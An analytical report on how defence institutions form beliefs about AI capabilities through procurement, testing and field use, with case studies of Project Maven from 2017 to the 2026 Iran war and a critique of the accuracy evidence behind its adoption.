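# How defence institutions form beliefs about AI capabilities when they buy and adopt it

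## How a defence ministry buys, tests and comes to trust a system

Defence ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports, predict engine failures and draft staff papers. They buy much of it from private companies, and for each use someone has to decide that the system can do the job. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

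An institutional belief about a system is whatever the organisation treats as true when it acts, regardless of what individuals inside it think. For example, a test engineer may be sure that a target-recognition model is useless in snow. But if the order to deploy the model to Norway includes no warning about snow, the institution believes, for practical purposes, that the model works there.

A defence ministry's records show what it believes about AI systems. A requirement shows what the buyers thought a system could do, a test report shows what testers checked, and training courses show which outputs operators learn to question. Budgets indicate how confident the buyers are. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Orders can be the clearest evidence. In its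 AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told staff to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This order makes sense only if newer models are generally better for military work, or if speed matters more than finding out whether they are.

Four offices recur in the American cases. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) handles AI policy and adoption across the Pentagon. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls "an effective demotion". The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing independently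 of the programmes being tested. GAO reviews the department from outside, on behalf of Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general audits and investigates from within, and answers to both the secretary and Congress.

### From a need to a system in use

A purchase traditionally starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do, which the buyer can use to hold a vendor to account. A joint process called JCIDS validated the armed services' requirements until August 2025, and the Pentagon has since abolished it. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes a replacement that ranks operational problems, ties money to them and brings companies in earlier through experiments. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), one service official welcomed the speed but wondered, "Are we moving faster in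 the right direction?" The people who write a requirement know the mission, but the vendor usually sees only the text and has no duty to deliver anything it leaves out. Officials on Maven, the Pentagon's flagship project for recognising objects in imagery, told GAO that the department first funded it without well-defined requirements, and that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

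Next the Pentagon invites offers through a solicitation, and a source-selection team compares them and picks a winner. The team reads each vendor's account of its own product and any trial results the solicitation required. Procurement law keeps this material confidential, so the future operators seldom learn what the losing bidders did better or what doubts the evaluators had about the winner. The team may also not know enough to question the right things. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Pentagon, complained of limited access to data scientists and software engineers.

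The deal takes one of two main forms. An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government buying. An other transaction agreement, a flexible instrument for research and prototypes, mostly falls outside those rules. Companies new to government work like these agreements because they can avoid special accounting systems and some disputes over intellectual property. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* records that other transaction agreements have been the default form of award on the department's software pathway since March 2025. GAO warns that they could reduce accountability and transparency. Under either form, the wording determines what the government can inspect later. If testers get no right to examine the training data or the model, they have to judge the product by how it behaves.

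Contractors and government testers both carry out developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification while it is still being developed. The contractor's engineers see their own results immediately, but government testers have tended to share theirs more slowly. Air Force Test Center officials said in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that testers typically shared nothing until somebody had signed the report, so a programme could continue development without knowing about a fault that government testers had already found.

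Operational testing, by contrast, checks whether ordinary users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions. Government testers run it, normally before full production or deployment. DOT&E must approve the test plans for major programmes, but GAO found that staff cuts in 2025 left it with less capacity for oversight. DOT&E's director advises the secretary and reports to Congress every year, and in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) the office promises "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". The results therefore reach the top of the department, but they don't automatically reach the people who use the system, who may lack the clearance to read a report or never hear that it exists.

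A system that runs on a government network also needs an authority to operate. The official who grants it judges security, meaning whether the software endangers the network or leaks data. This step doesn't require anyone to measure whether the system's answers are right, so a chatbot that invents half its references can still hold a valid authority to operate. Because the name sounds like approval of the whole product, people far from the decision can easily mistake it for that.

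The next stage is fielding, when units receive the system and train on it. Monitoring follows and should catch any decline in performance. By then operators know things about the system that the testers did not, but they may not write them down. In a civilian case that GAO reviewed, staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency saw that a damage-assessment model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to do poorly on imagery from regions it had not been trained on. They told the vendor but kept no record, and the agency later extended its use of that vendor by 12 months. The Pentagon did not require its own buyers to record such lessons either.

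### Measures of performance

Suppose a program searches aerial images containing 100 trucks. It marks 120 objects, of which 80 are trucks. Its detection rate (also called recall), the share of real objects it finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 80 out of 120, or about 67%. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, defines both terms this way.

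A system can meet its contract specification and still be useless to the buyer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector whose contract rewards only a high detection rate. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector gives too many false alarms for soldiers to use it.

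The same software's precision also changes with the setting. A truck finder might detect 80% of trucks and wrongly mark 1% of the image squares that have no truck in them. If testers give it 1,000 squares, half of them with a truck, it marks 400 trucks and 5 empty squares, a precision of almost 99%. Over open country, perhaps one square in a thousand holds a truck. In 100,000 such squares, the program finds 80 of the 100 trucks and wrongly marks 999 empty squares, so its precision drops to about 7%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not reveal this drop. A program that never marked anything would score 99.9% over the same country.

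None of these figures means much without a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same task under the same conditions. A detection rate of 80% looks poor if analysts with the same images and time find 95 of the 100 trucks, but very good if they find 60.

A test score also depends on which images the testers used. If a vendor trains its model on photographs of one airbase in summer, and the testers use more photographs of that airbase from the same week, a high score may show only that the model has learned that airbase. Held-out test data, which the vendor has never seen, gives a fairer result. In this case, it would be photographs of other bases that the government took and did not share. In the Department of Defense manual, a "test dataset" is one that developers and testers share, and only an "independent test dataset" is withheld from developers, so a briefing slide that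 says a model did well on test data could mean either.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an analyst working alone might mistake one bus in ten for a truck. If software labels every bus a truck, the same analyst might accept four in ten of those labels. A tester who assumed the analyst would still get only one in ten wrong would overrate the pair. Under the manual, testers therefore evaluate the human and the machine together, including whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS 2025).

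### Why AI fits the sequence badly

The Pentagon built these steps around aircraft, missiles and other hardware. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of heights, speeds and weather within which its behaviour mostly changes smoothly. Testers can fly a selection of points in that range and estimate what happens between them. Where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, they can use physics to predict it. The Department of Defense guidebook says that testers often can't rely on either smooth changes or predictable exceptions with machine-learning models, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, failures can occur anywhere between the tested points, and usually no theory predicts where. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure average and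 worst-case performance separately, and actively search for failures to measure the worst case.

A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which the vendor usually holds. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many of AI researchers' testing methods are inadequate for defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another has to test it. The manual's solution is to write access to data and models into the contract, which works only if someone plans for it several steps before testing starts.

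The mismatch in timing is worse. GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the Pentagon now wants each new one within 30 days, so a thorough test report may describe a version that is no longer in use. Software also has no production line to hold back until testing is finished. The Department of Defense manual deals with this by extending testing into the system's working life, with a plan that lists which changes should trigger a new test.

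That manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The developmental-test guidebook discusses generative AI in about a page and calls the testing of it "still in its infancy", but GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional. Generative AI is hard to test because a general-purpose model has no single task, and a good score on one task is little evidence that it will do well on another. With a truck finder, a tester can count how often it misses trucks or marks things that are not trucks. The Department of War wants to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, which they will use to summarise contracts, write code, translate and do things that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements.

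The old sequence may not have served hardware well, and speed and testing can be compatible. GAO itself criticises late, one-off testing. It wants testers involved from the start, repeated short tests and constant feedback from users. It also says that programmes regularly start with optimistic assumptions about how they will do in testing, then blame the tests for the delay when those assumptions prove wrong. The Pentagon's reformers agree with part of this criticism. Their acquisition strategy promises more hands-on testers and better ranges, but it also cuts test oversight and returns most of it to the armed services, which buy the systems. The January AI strategy goes further. It calls for removing "blockers" to test and evaluation, data sharing, contracting and hiring, and it sets up a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements.

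### Four routes to a belief

An institution forms beliefs about an AI system from one or more of four sources: vendor claims, demonstrations, formal tests and use in the field.

A buyer's first information about a system is usually free and comes from vendor claims in sales briefings, published benchmark scores and the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and weaknesses. The vendor knows the most about how the model was made, but also gains the most if the buyer interprets these claims favourably. GAO found that some companies offered AI features to agencies that had stated no requirement for them. Those agencies therefore had no standard of their own for judging the offers.

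A demonstration lets officials watch a system work, which can quickly expose an empty promise and show users what they might do with the tool. But whoever stages it chooses the images, the network and the task, and a success shows that the system can do the task but doesn't show how often it will succeed. Demonstrations are becoming more important in American purchasing because the Department of War plans to replace the long studies of alternatives that used to precede a major programme with demonstrations and experiments.

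In a formal test, the testers set the task and the measure in advance and count failures as well as successes. Formal testing is the only one of the four routes designed to produce a detection rate or a precision figure that a sceptic could check. It is also the slowest, and its results hold only for the version, data and conditions that the testers used.

Field use exposes a system to real conditions that tests can only imitate. The Department of War intends to base future funding decisions for AI tools "principally" on metrics of usage and mission impact. Mission impact is hard to measure. Usage is easy to measure, but it rises when a tool is convenient or when people stop checking it, as well as when it is accurate. Operators also notice some errors more easily than others. An analyst notices when the software labels a bus as a truck, but nothing on the screen marks a truck that it missed.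 Measuring the detection rate in the field therefore requires someone to search a sample of the raw images by hand, which takes time from the analysts the software was supposed to relieve.

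## Project Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps, 2017 to 2024

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than the military's analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

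On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, signed a memo that set up a team to bring AI to the problem. The team, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, became known as Project Maven. The memo's broad aim, quoted in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), was to "integrate artificial intelligence and machine learning more effectively across operations". Maven's first task was the much narrower one of applying computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images, to the drone footage.

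Much of what the public knows about Maven's early years comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells her account of how the project won approval. The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer. Work asked for a demonstration, so a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one particular kind of object appeared, which impressed Work. The demonstration was reasonable evidence that software could pick out an object in drone video, but not that it would do so reliably or over different terrain.

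In public, Maven was a tool for intelligence analysts. Manson told The Wire China that some of its founders had wanted it for targeting from the start, but for several years people avoided the word even in internal discussions. An officer choosing what to strike can tolerate far fewer errors than an analyst sorting video, so targeting needed a stricter standard, which a team that avoided mentioning it could hardly set.

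### Somalia and Afghanistan

Robert Work wanted algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, and the team met that deadline by sending them to special operations forces in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a team member knew a commander there and that a failure in Somalia would upset fewer people. These reasons for choosing Somalia had little to do with testing.

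The first version did badly, and the operators disconnected it. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". The software analysed each video frame separately, so it could detect a truck in one frame, miss it in the next and detect it again a moment later. This made the labels flicker on and off, which distracted the analysts, and the software also marked far too much.

Maven then sent out a specialist who understood the work of watching drone screens. The specialist helped the analysts with their ordinary duties, persuaded them to try the algorithms again and worked out with them how to display the results. For example, a solid blob over a person might hide a weapon on their shoulder, whereas a box around them would leave it visible. Then, during a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Even sceptics on Maven's own side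 began to change their minds, though Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

More than half of Maven's detections in this period were wrong, according to Kraus. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the following year.

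A much better figure of about 80% accuracy also circulated for the early field trials. Both this figure and the high error rate could be correct if "accuracy" meant the detection rate. A model that found 80 of 100 vehicles but also marked 90 other things would have a detection rate of 80%, and more than half of its marks would still be wrong. Without knowing which measure the trials used, a reader can't tell whether 80% was a good result for the analysts.

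The success stories from these years have a similar problem, because people remember the cases where Maven did well. In one of them, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. That speed could save a life, but to know whether Maven would help on an ordinary day, the team also needed to count how often Maven missed people and how often it mistook other objects for people.

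They found that kind of measurement difficult. One reason, Manson told The Wire China, was that nobody had a baseline for how well human analysts did the same job. Maven's staff also argued that the comparison was unfair, since algorithms could search vast areas that no human could cover and then pass what they found to a person to check. They had a point, because even a poor detector may find something useful in footage that nobody would otherwise watch. However, someone still has to check every false alarm, and the project existed because there were too few people to look at everything.

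Training data was also a problem. The military had several years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and the team could not make it work with current systems. People had to label each new image by hand, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 of them. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial labelling firms did better, but not always. Poor labels harm both the model and the assessment of it, because developers train the model on them and testers often score it against them.

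Maven still spread, reaching more than 60 sites by the end of 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google, which had supplied some of the algorithms, let its contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. The team kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by a startup called Xnor.ai, until Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and ended the work. Relying on outside suppliers meant that analysts could spend years learning how a model behaved and then lose it because of a company merger.

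### New terrain and new targets

Maven's developers had trained the early models largely on footage from the Middle East and other dry places. In Afghanistan the models had success rates of about 70%, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, the rate dropped to 30%. Manson told The Wire China that performance "completely collapsed to 30 percent accuracy or lower".

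The algorithms failed again in Ukraine in 2022, when they could not recognise objects in snow or Russian tanks. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other vendors to retrain their models, sometimes overnight. The scores recovered, but this took time in the opening weeks of the war, when fast and reliable information mattered most. In 2021 and 2022, the team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

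Manson's interviews and the reviews of her book describe these percentages as accuracy, success rates and detection scores without defining the terms, so 70% in Afghanistan may not mean that the software found seven people in ten. The size of the drop is more informative than either level, if the team measured performance the same way in both places. There is also reason to believe the drop was real. Kraus raises the possibility that Manson sometimes received a curated view from people who wanted to control Maven's story, but they would have had little reason to invent failures like these.

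By May 2022 American officers were frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a term they used to avoid the legal meaning of "target". On some days they passed 70, and the record was 267. These figures don't show what share of the points was correct, or how many were first found by an algorithm. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, so people still had a lot of filtering to do. At that rate, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 false detections.

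The Pentagon did eventually learn to collect data for new settings in advance. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, long before it might need to recognise them in a war. When the team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, and it had to overcome some resistance to get the data. The ship algorithms later worked well enough to be demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even so, Manson says their accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Some of them run on boats with only one camera, where a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking, a problem that more images of ships would not solve alone.

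### What the early contracts left out

The Pentagon wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, so Maven's first contracts lacked clear requirements, which gave officials little leverage over vendors. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and took over Maven's computer vision work in 2022, described this problem to GAO.

In later contracts, officials added metrics and requirements for model performance so that they could judge a vendor's work against users' needs. They also gave small contracts to several AI companies and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. After a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, they wrote more specific terms on data ownership, though they told GAO that they still needed more training on the subject. These improvements came slowly. In April 2026, nine years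 after the founding memo, GAO still described officials as "now adding" the performance requirements.

Strict requirements might not have helped in 2017. Nobody knew what detection rate was achievable over Somalia, or how well human analysts did there, so any number in a contract would have been a guess. A vendor could also have met it on easy footage. Even without knowing the right number, though, the Pentagon could have required vendors to report results separately for each kind of terrain and to submit their models to tests on unseen images. Terms like these might have revealed the weakness over jungle before the models reached the Philippines.

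The Pentagon's inspector general took a more favourable view of the contracts, concluding in a January 2022 report, which Probasco quotes, that the Maven team had "successfully monitored and managed" them. Its one criticism was that the team had not documented its methods thoroughly enough. Existing procedures for Pentagon buyers did not cover the close monitoring that AI needs, and the inspector general wanted the team to write down what it did so that other programmes could copy it.

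The two verdicts are compatible. An attentive manager can notice that a vendor is doing poorly and let its contract run out, even if the contract doesn't entitle the government to a better model. The inspector general was also evaluating how the team managed its contracts, and a team can manage a contract well and still receive software that doesn't work. The report therefore provides little evidence about accuracy. The inspector general's complaint about documentation is more relevant to what the Pentagon learned, because it suggests that much of the team's knowledge was in people's heads.

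### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice to crises around the world, began testing Maven for targeting. By then Cukor had persuaded the software company Palantir to build the Maven Smart System, which shows detections on a map alongside information from many other sources and passes strike requests through the chain of command. The corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

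In each exercise, soldiers practised the whole process of finding a possible target, identifying and locating it, checking that it was lawful to attack, ranking it against others, assigning it to a unit and firing. They began with simple simulations and worked up to live rounds against practice targets. The fullest public account is Probasco's, based on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. The corps gave her team access and data under an agreement, and she set out to explain how a successful system came about. Her account is good evidence of how people worked, but it contains no detection rates.

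The work ran in 90-day cycles. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's officer for AI in artillery, set goals for each cycle, companies developed software to meet them, and a military exercise quickly showed whether it worked. Soldiers then said what was wrong before the next cycle began. The programme sometimes gave the same task to more than one company to compare them. It did this with several computer vision vendors, two user interface designers and two cloud providers. A contractor called ECS Federal recruited companies and removed them when they were no longer needed. At least 21 companies took part, and some of Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70.

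One of these companies, MORSE Corporation, was responsible for testing the algorithms continuously. This had two advantages over a single test at the end: the companies that made the algorithms were not the only ones judging them, and testing could keep up with software that changed every few months. But it was less independent than testing by an outside office, because MORSE worked in the same programme as the companies whose products it tested.

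Engineers from the companies sat beside soldiers and marines during exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. Developers could therefore hear about problems directly from users instead of reading about them in a report months later. For example, when soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm worse, they went to its developers, who improved it for a range of conditions. But the engineers' presence also makes the exercises harder to interpret, because a unit with an expert on hand will probably get more out of the software than one given only a login and a manual. Good results at Scarlet Dragon might therefore not carry over to the rest of the Army.

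Many soldiers were sceptical at first, and one said the technology didn't work. Experience won them over, but they still didn't trust every part of it. Users in Somalia had given up on the whole product, but the corps's operators switched off an algorithm when they noticed its accuracy dropping and kept using the rest of the system. They could do this only because they had a fairly good idea of when each part could be trusted. This is probably the best evidence in Maven's early history that users knew the software's limits.

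Users still have to notice that an algorithm is failing before they can switch it off, which is hard when the error is a missed object. Exercises can help because whoever places the practice targets knows where they are and can count the ones the system missed, but in a real war nobody has a complete list of targets to check against.

Probasco treats the freedom from fixed requirements as a strength, whereas officials told GAO that the lack of them was a problem. These views conflict less than they seem to, because regular trials with real users at the corps served some of the purposes that a written requirement normally serves. O'Callaghan could set a goal, watch soldiers try the result within three months and change direction. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it handled targets, not by whether the developers had reached their planned milestones.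 A buyer who never meets the users, or sees them only once a year, needs a written requirement much more.

### Comparing Maven with people

In 2024 the press reported on tests comparing Maven with human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The project had lacked such a human baseline in its first years.

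Little about the design of these tests is public. It is unclear how many images they used, whether the analysts and the software saw the same ones, how long the analysts had, and how the scoring treated false alarms. An analyst with unlimited time and a single clear photograph has a much easier job than one searching a whole province against a deadline. The tests also compared the analysts against the software, although the corps used them together. Its commanders needed to know whether the same analysts did better with Maven than without it, which neither figure measures. Both figures come from an early stage of the technology and don't show what current models can do.

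A second comparison from the same period was far more favourable. Probasco writes that the corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the targeting cell that dealt with urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that many regard as the most efficient in American military history. She says the corps used roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

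Probasco doesn't explain how anyone measured "performance". It might mean the number of targets handled in an hour, the time from finding a target to firing at it, or something else. One cell was working in a war and the other in an exercise. The headcounts may not be comparable either. She writes that the corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include many people outside the cell. The 2024 figure apparently leaves out the engineers, satellite operators and cloud providers who supported the corps. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco and adds no evidence of its own.

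A large saving in staff is plausible, though, even with image recognition that did worse than people. Cukor has said that before these systems his colleagues spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A Pentagon official described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Software that puts everything on one map and passes requests along automatically would save much of that labour, whether or not its algorithms were good at recognising tanks. The claim about 20 people may mostly reflect these improvements in combining and moving data, so an official who concluded from it that Maven's computer vision was excellent would have been mistaken.

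The Army's leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. Twenty people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision. An officer Manson interviewed described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace a human check might catch an obvious mistake, such as a school bus in the sky, but would be much less likely to catch a plausible one. Fewer people and faster decisions are evidence of efficiency, but the corps would have needed a separate measure of how many decisions were right.

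### How much depended on a few officers

Some of the 18th Airborne Corps's advantages did not depend on personalities. It deployed often, so its soldiers had a practical reason to want better tools, and from 2022 the war in Ukraine tested the software every day. The programme's flexible contracts let it change companies quickly. Some of those companies worked at a loss, or before their contracts were final, because the technical problems interested them or they thought the work was important. As Probasco herself points out, that can't be a normal basis for buying software. A small startup may not be able to afford it.

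But the same results are hard to imagine without a handful of officers. Work provided money and protection from above. Cukor ran Maven until late 2021 and moved it from intelligence analysis towards operations, against the wishes of some in the intelligence community who had other plans for the funding. O'Callaghan understood artillery, the limits of AI and the Army's contracting rules, which Probasco compares to speaking three languages. Kurilla championed the work at the corps and again as head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. His successor at the corps, General Chris Donahue, expanded the use of Maven for Ukraine.

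Relying on such people had drawbacks. Cukor's team cut corners, and Manson says Cukor told staff not to break the law but minded much less about breaking policy. The Marine Corps later reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture at Maven. Colleagues also accused him of favouring Palantir, which he denies, and Manson believes no investigation upheld that accusation. His defenders would reply that a more cautious officer would probably have produced a study instead of a working system, and the Pentagon's usual slowness gives that argument some support.

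The knowledge also spread slowly. The Pentagon had created Maven largely because it was concerned about China, yet the team had enormous difficulty persuading Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, to use it. Rival contractors and existing programmes may have contributed as much to this as doubts about AI. The command adopted the Maven Smart System after years of delay. In 2024 the corps's version still had no guaranteed long-term funding, although part of the original project had become a programme of record, an approved programme with its own line in the budget.

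Officers change posts every few years, so what they learn about a system leaves with them unless someone writes it down. In January 2022 the inspector general asked the Maven team to record what it had learned, but in September 2025 the Pentagon still did not require its AI buyers to do so. It has since agreed to introduce such a requirement, as GAO recommended.

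## Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Nearly all the figures published since then measure Maven's output and speed, although a war on this scale could also have shown how often it was right.

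### How the Maven Smart System works

Palantir's platform combines the output of Maven's computer vision models with data from other organisations, so a mistaken target can originate in the models, the platform or the other organisations' data.

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The data include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Maven puts them on a single map, so an analyst can compare a radar image with a video without changing programs.

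Computer vision models search incoming video and satellite images and mark each potential target with a yellow box on the user's screen. A person then confirms or rejects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward, but its value depends on what the person can see. The artillery officer who told Manson about repeatedly clicking "accept" was initially sceptical. Even after he changed his mind, he had little idea why the machine had flagged each target, according to GZERO Media (2026).

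Once the user selects a target, an algorithm suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that the system also proposed attack routes and munitions in Iran. Comparing the options helps an officer hit a target efficiently, but it doesn't test whether the target is the right one.

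Language models are a more recent addition to Maven. During the war the system used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since taken steps to remove. Users can ask such a model questions in ordinary language, upload documents for it to analyse and get suggestions for what to do next. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets on the first day of the war.

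Summaries make checking harder. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look at the picture inside it, but checking a paragraph that summarises 3,000 detections would mean going back to the detections, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

### What the wartime figures count

Sources use the figure of 1,000 targets to mean different things. CSIS counts targets that American forces struck with Maven's help, whereas Kane and Chaudhry count roughly 1,000 targets that the system generated and prioritised. Neither says how many of these targets planners had chosen before the war. A military has the most targets prepared in advance on the first day of a campaign, so that day may be a poor guide to how quickly Maven helps people find new ones.

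The claimed tenfold improvement also depends on the baseline. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is a big increase but far short of tenfold. CSIS must be using a slower baseline than the invasion, perhaps the normal pace of targeting with a normal-sized staff.

Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over the whole 38-day campaign, or about 340 a day. This total includes any strikes in which Maven played little part.

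They also cite a claim by Project Maven that targeting has since sped up to 5,000 targets a day. Manson, in GZERO Media's account, describes this as the number of targets the system can process in a day with language models, compared with about 1,000 without them. Nothing in the campaign totals suggests that Central Command hit anything like 5,000 targets in a day.

An anonymous NGA official gave Manson similar ratios, saying that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Starting from 100 targets a day, that gives 1,000 and then 5,000. The claims about speed may therefore all come from one estimate inside the programme. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

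### The memo of 9 March

Nine days after the war began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon officials that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which would give it the long-term funding that the 18th Airborne Corps's version had lacked in 2024. He moved oversight of Maven to the CDAO within 30 days. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

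Feinberg's stated reason was that the Pentagon had to invest now to "maintain our data-driven decision advantage". He wanted to integrate AI more deeply across the armed forces and make AI-enabled decisions the basis of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and their allies. He cites no test result or error rate in the passage CSIS quotes.

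The memo shows that the Pentagon believed in Maven enough to build its command network around it. It doesn't prove that the first week's strikes persuaded Feinberg, because he may have decided before the war. His reason would also have been difficult to check. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding CJADC2 and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals, so it had no agreed way to measure Maven's contribution.

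The system's popularity may also have counted in its favour. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for over two years, from which CSIS infers that there are now about 80,000. This growth is good evidence that staff find the platform useful, but they might find it useful for the map even if they ignored the yellow boxes.

### Speed and correctness

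If 1% of the 13,000 strikes hit something that was not a proper target, that would be 130 mistakes. At 5%, it would be 650. All the war's figures for speed and volume are consistent with either error rate.

No accuracy figure for Maven later than 2024 appears to be public. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry cited the 2024 comparison with the corps's analysts as the most recent result available. Air Force Times also relied on the 2024 data when it covered the school strike.

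CSIS is still optimistic about Maven. It argues that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the software does the first pass and people can easily check its labels. It also says that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024. Some improvement is very likely, because the developers have had two more years to collect data and retrain models, and much of Iran looks more like the dry terrain in their early footage than the Philippines or a snowy Ukraine did. But CSIS relies on Palantir's documents, Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and press reports, and it gives no new test score.

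The argument about judgement also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the preparation of a target from an hour to ten minutes, analysts could use some of the other 50 minutes to look for signs of civilians, or use all of them to prepare five more targets. The tempo of strikes in Iran suggests that Central Command used much of the time saved to strike more, but without staff numbers it is impossible to say how much attention each target got.

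Kane and Chaudhry take the opposite view, that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. This is plainly true of outsiders, but they infer it about insiders from the Pentagon's lack of independent facilities for measuring the system. Classified test scores may well exist, since the corps's programme employed a company to test its algorithms continuously. But even good scores on test images would not show how many identifications were correct in Iran. Somebody would have to check a sample of identifications from the campaign against what was really there.

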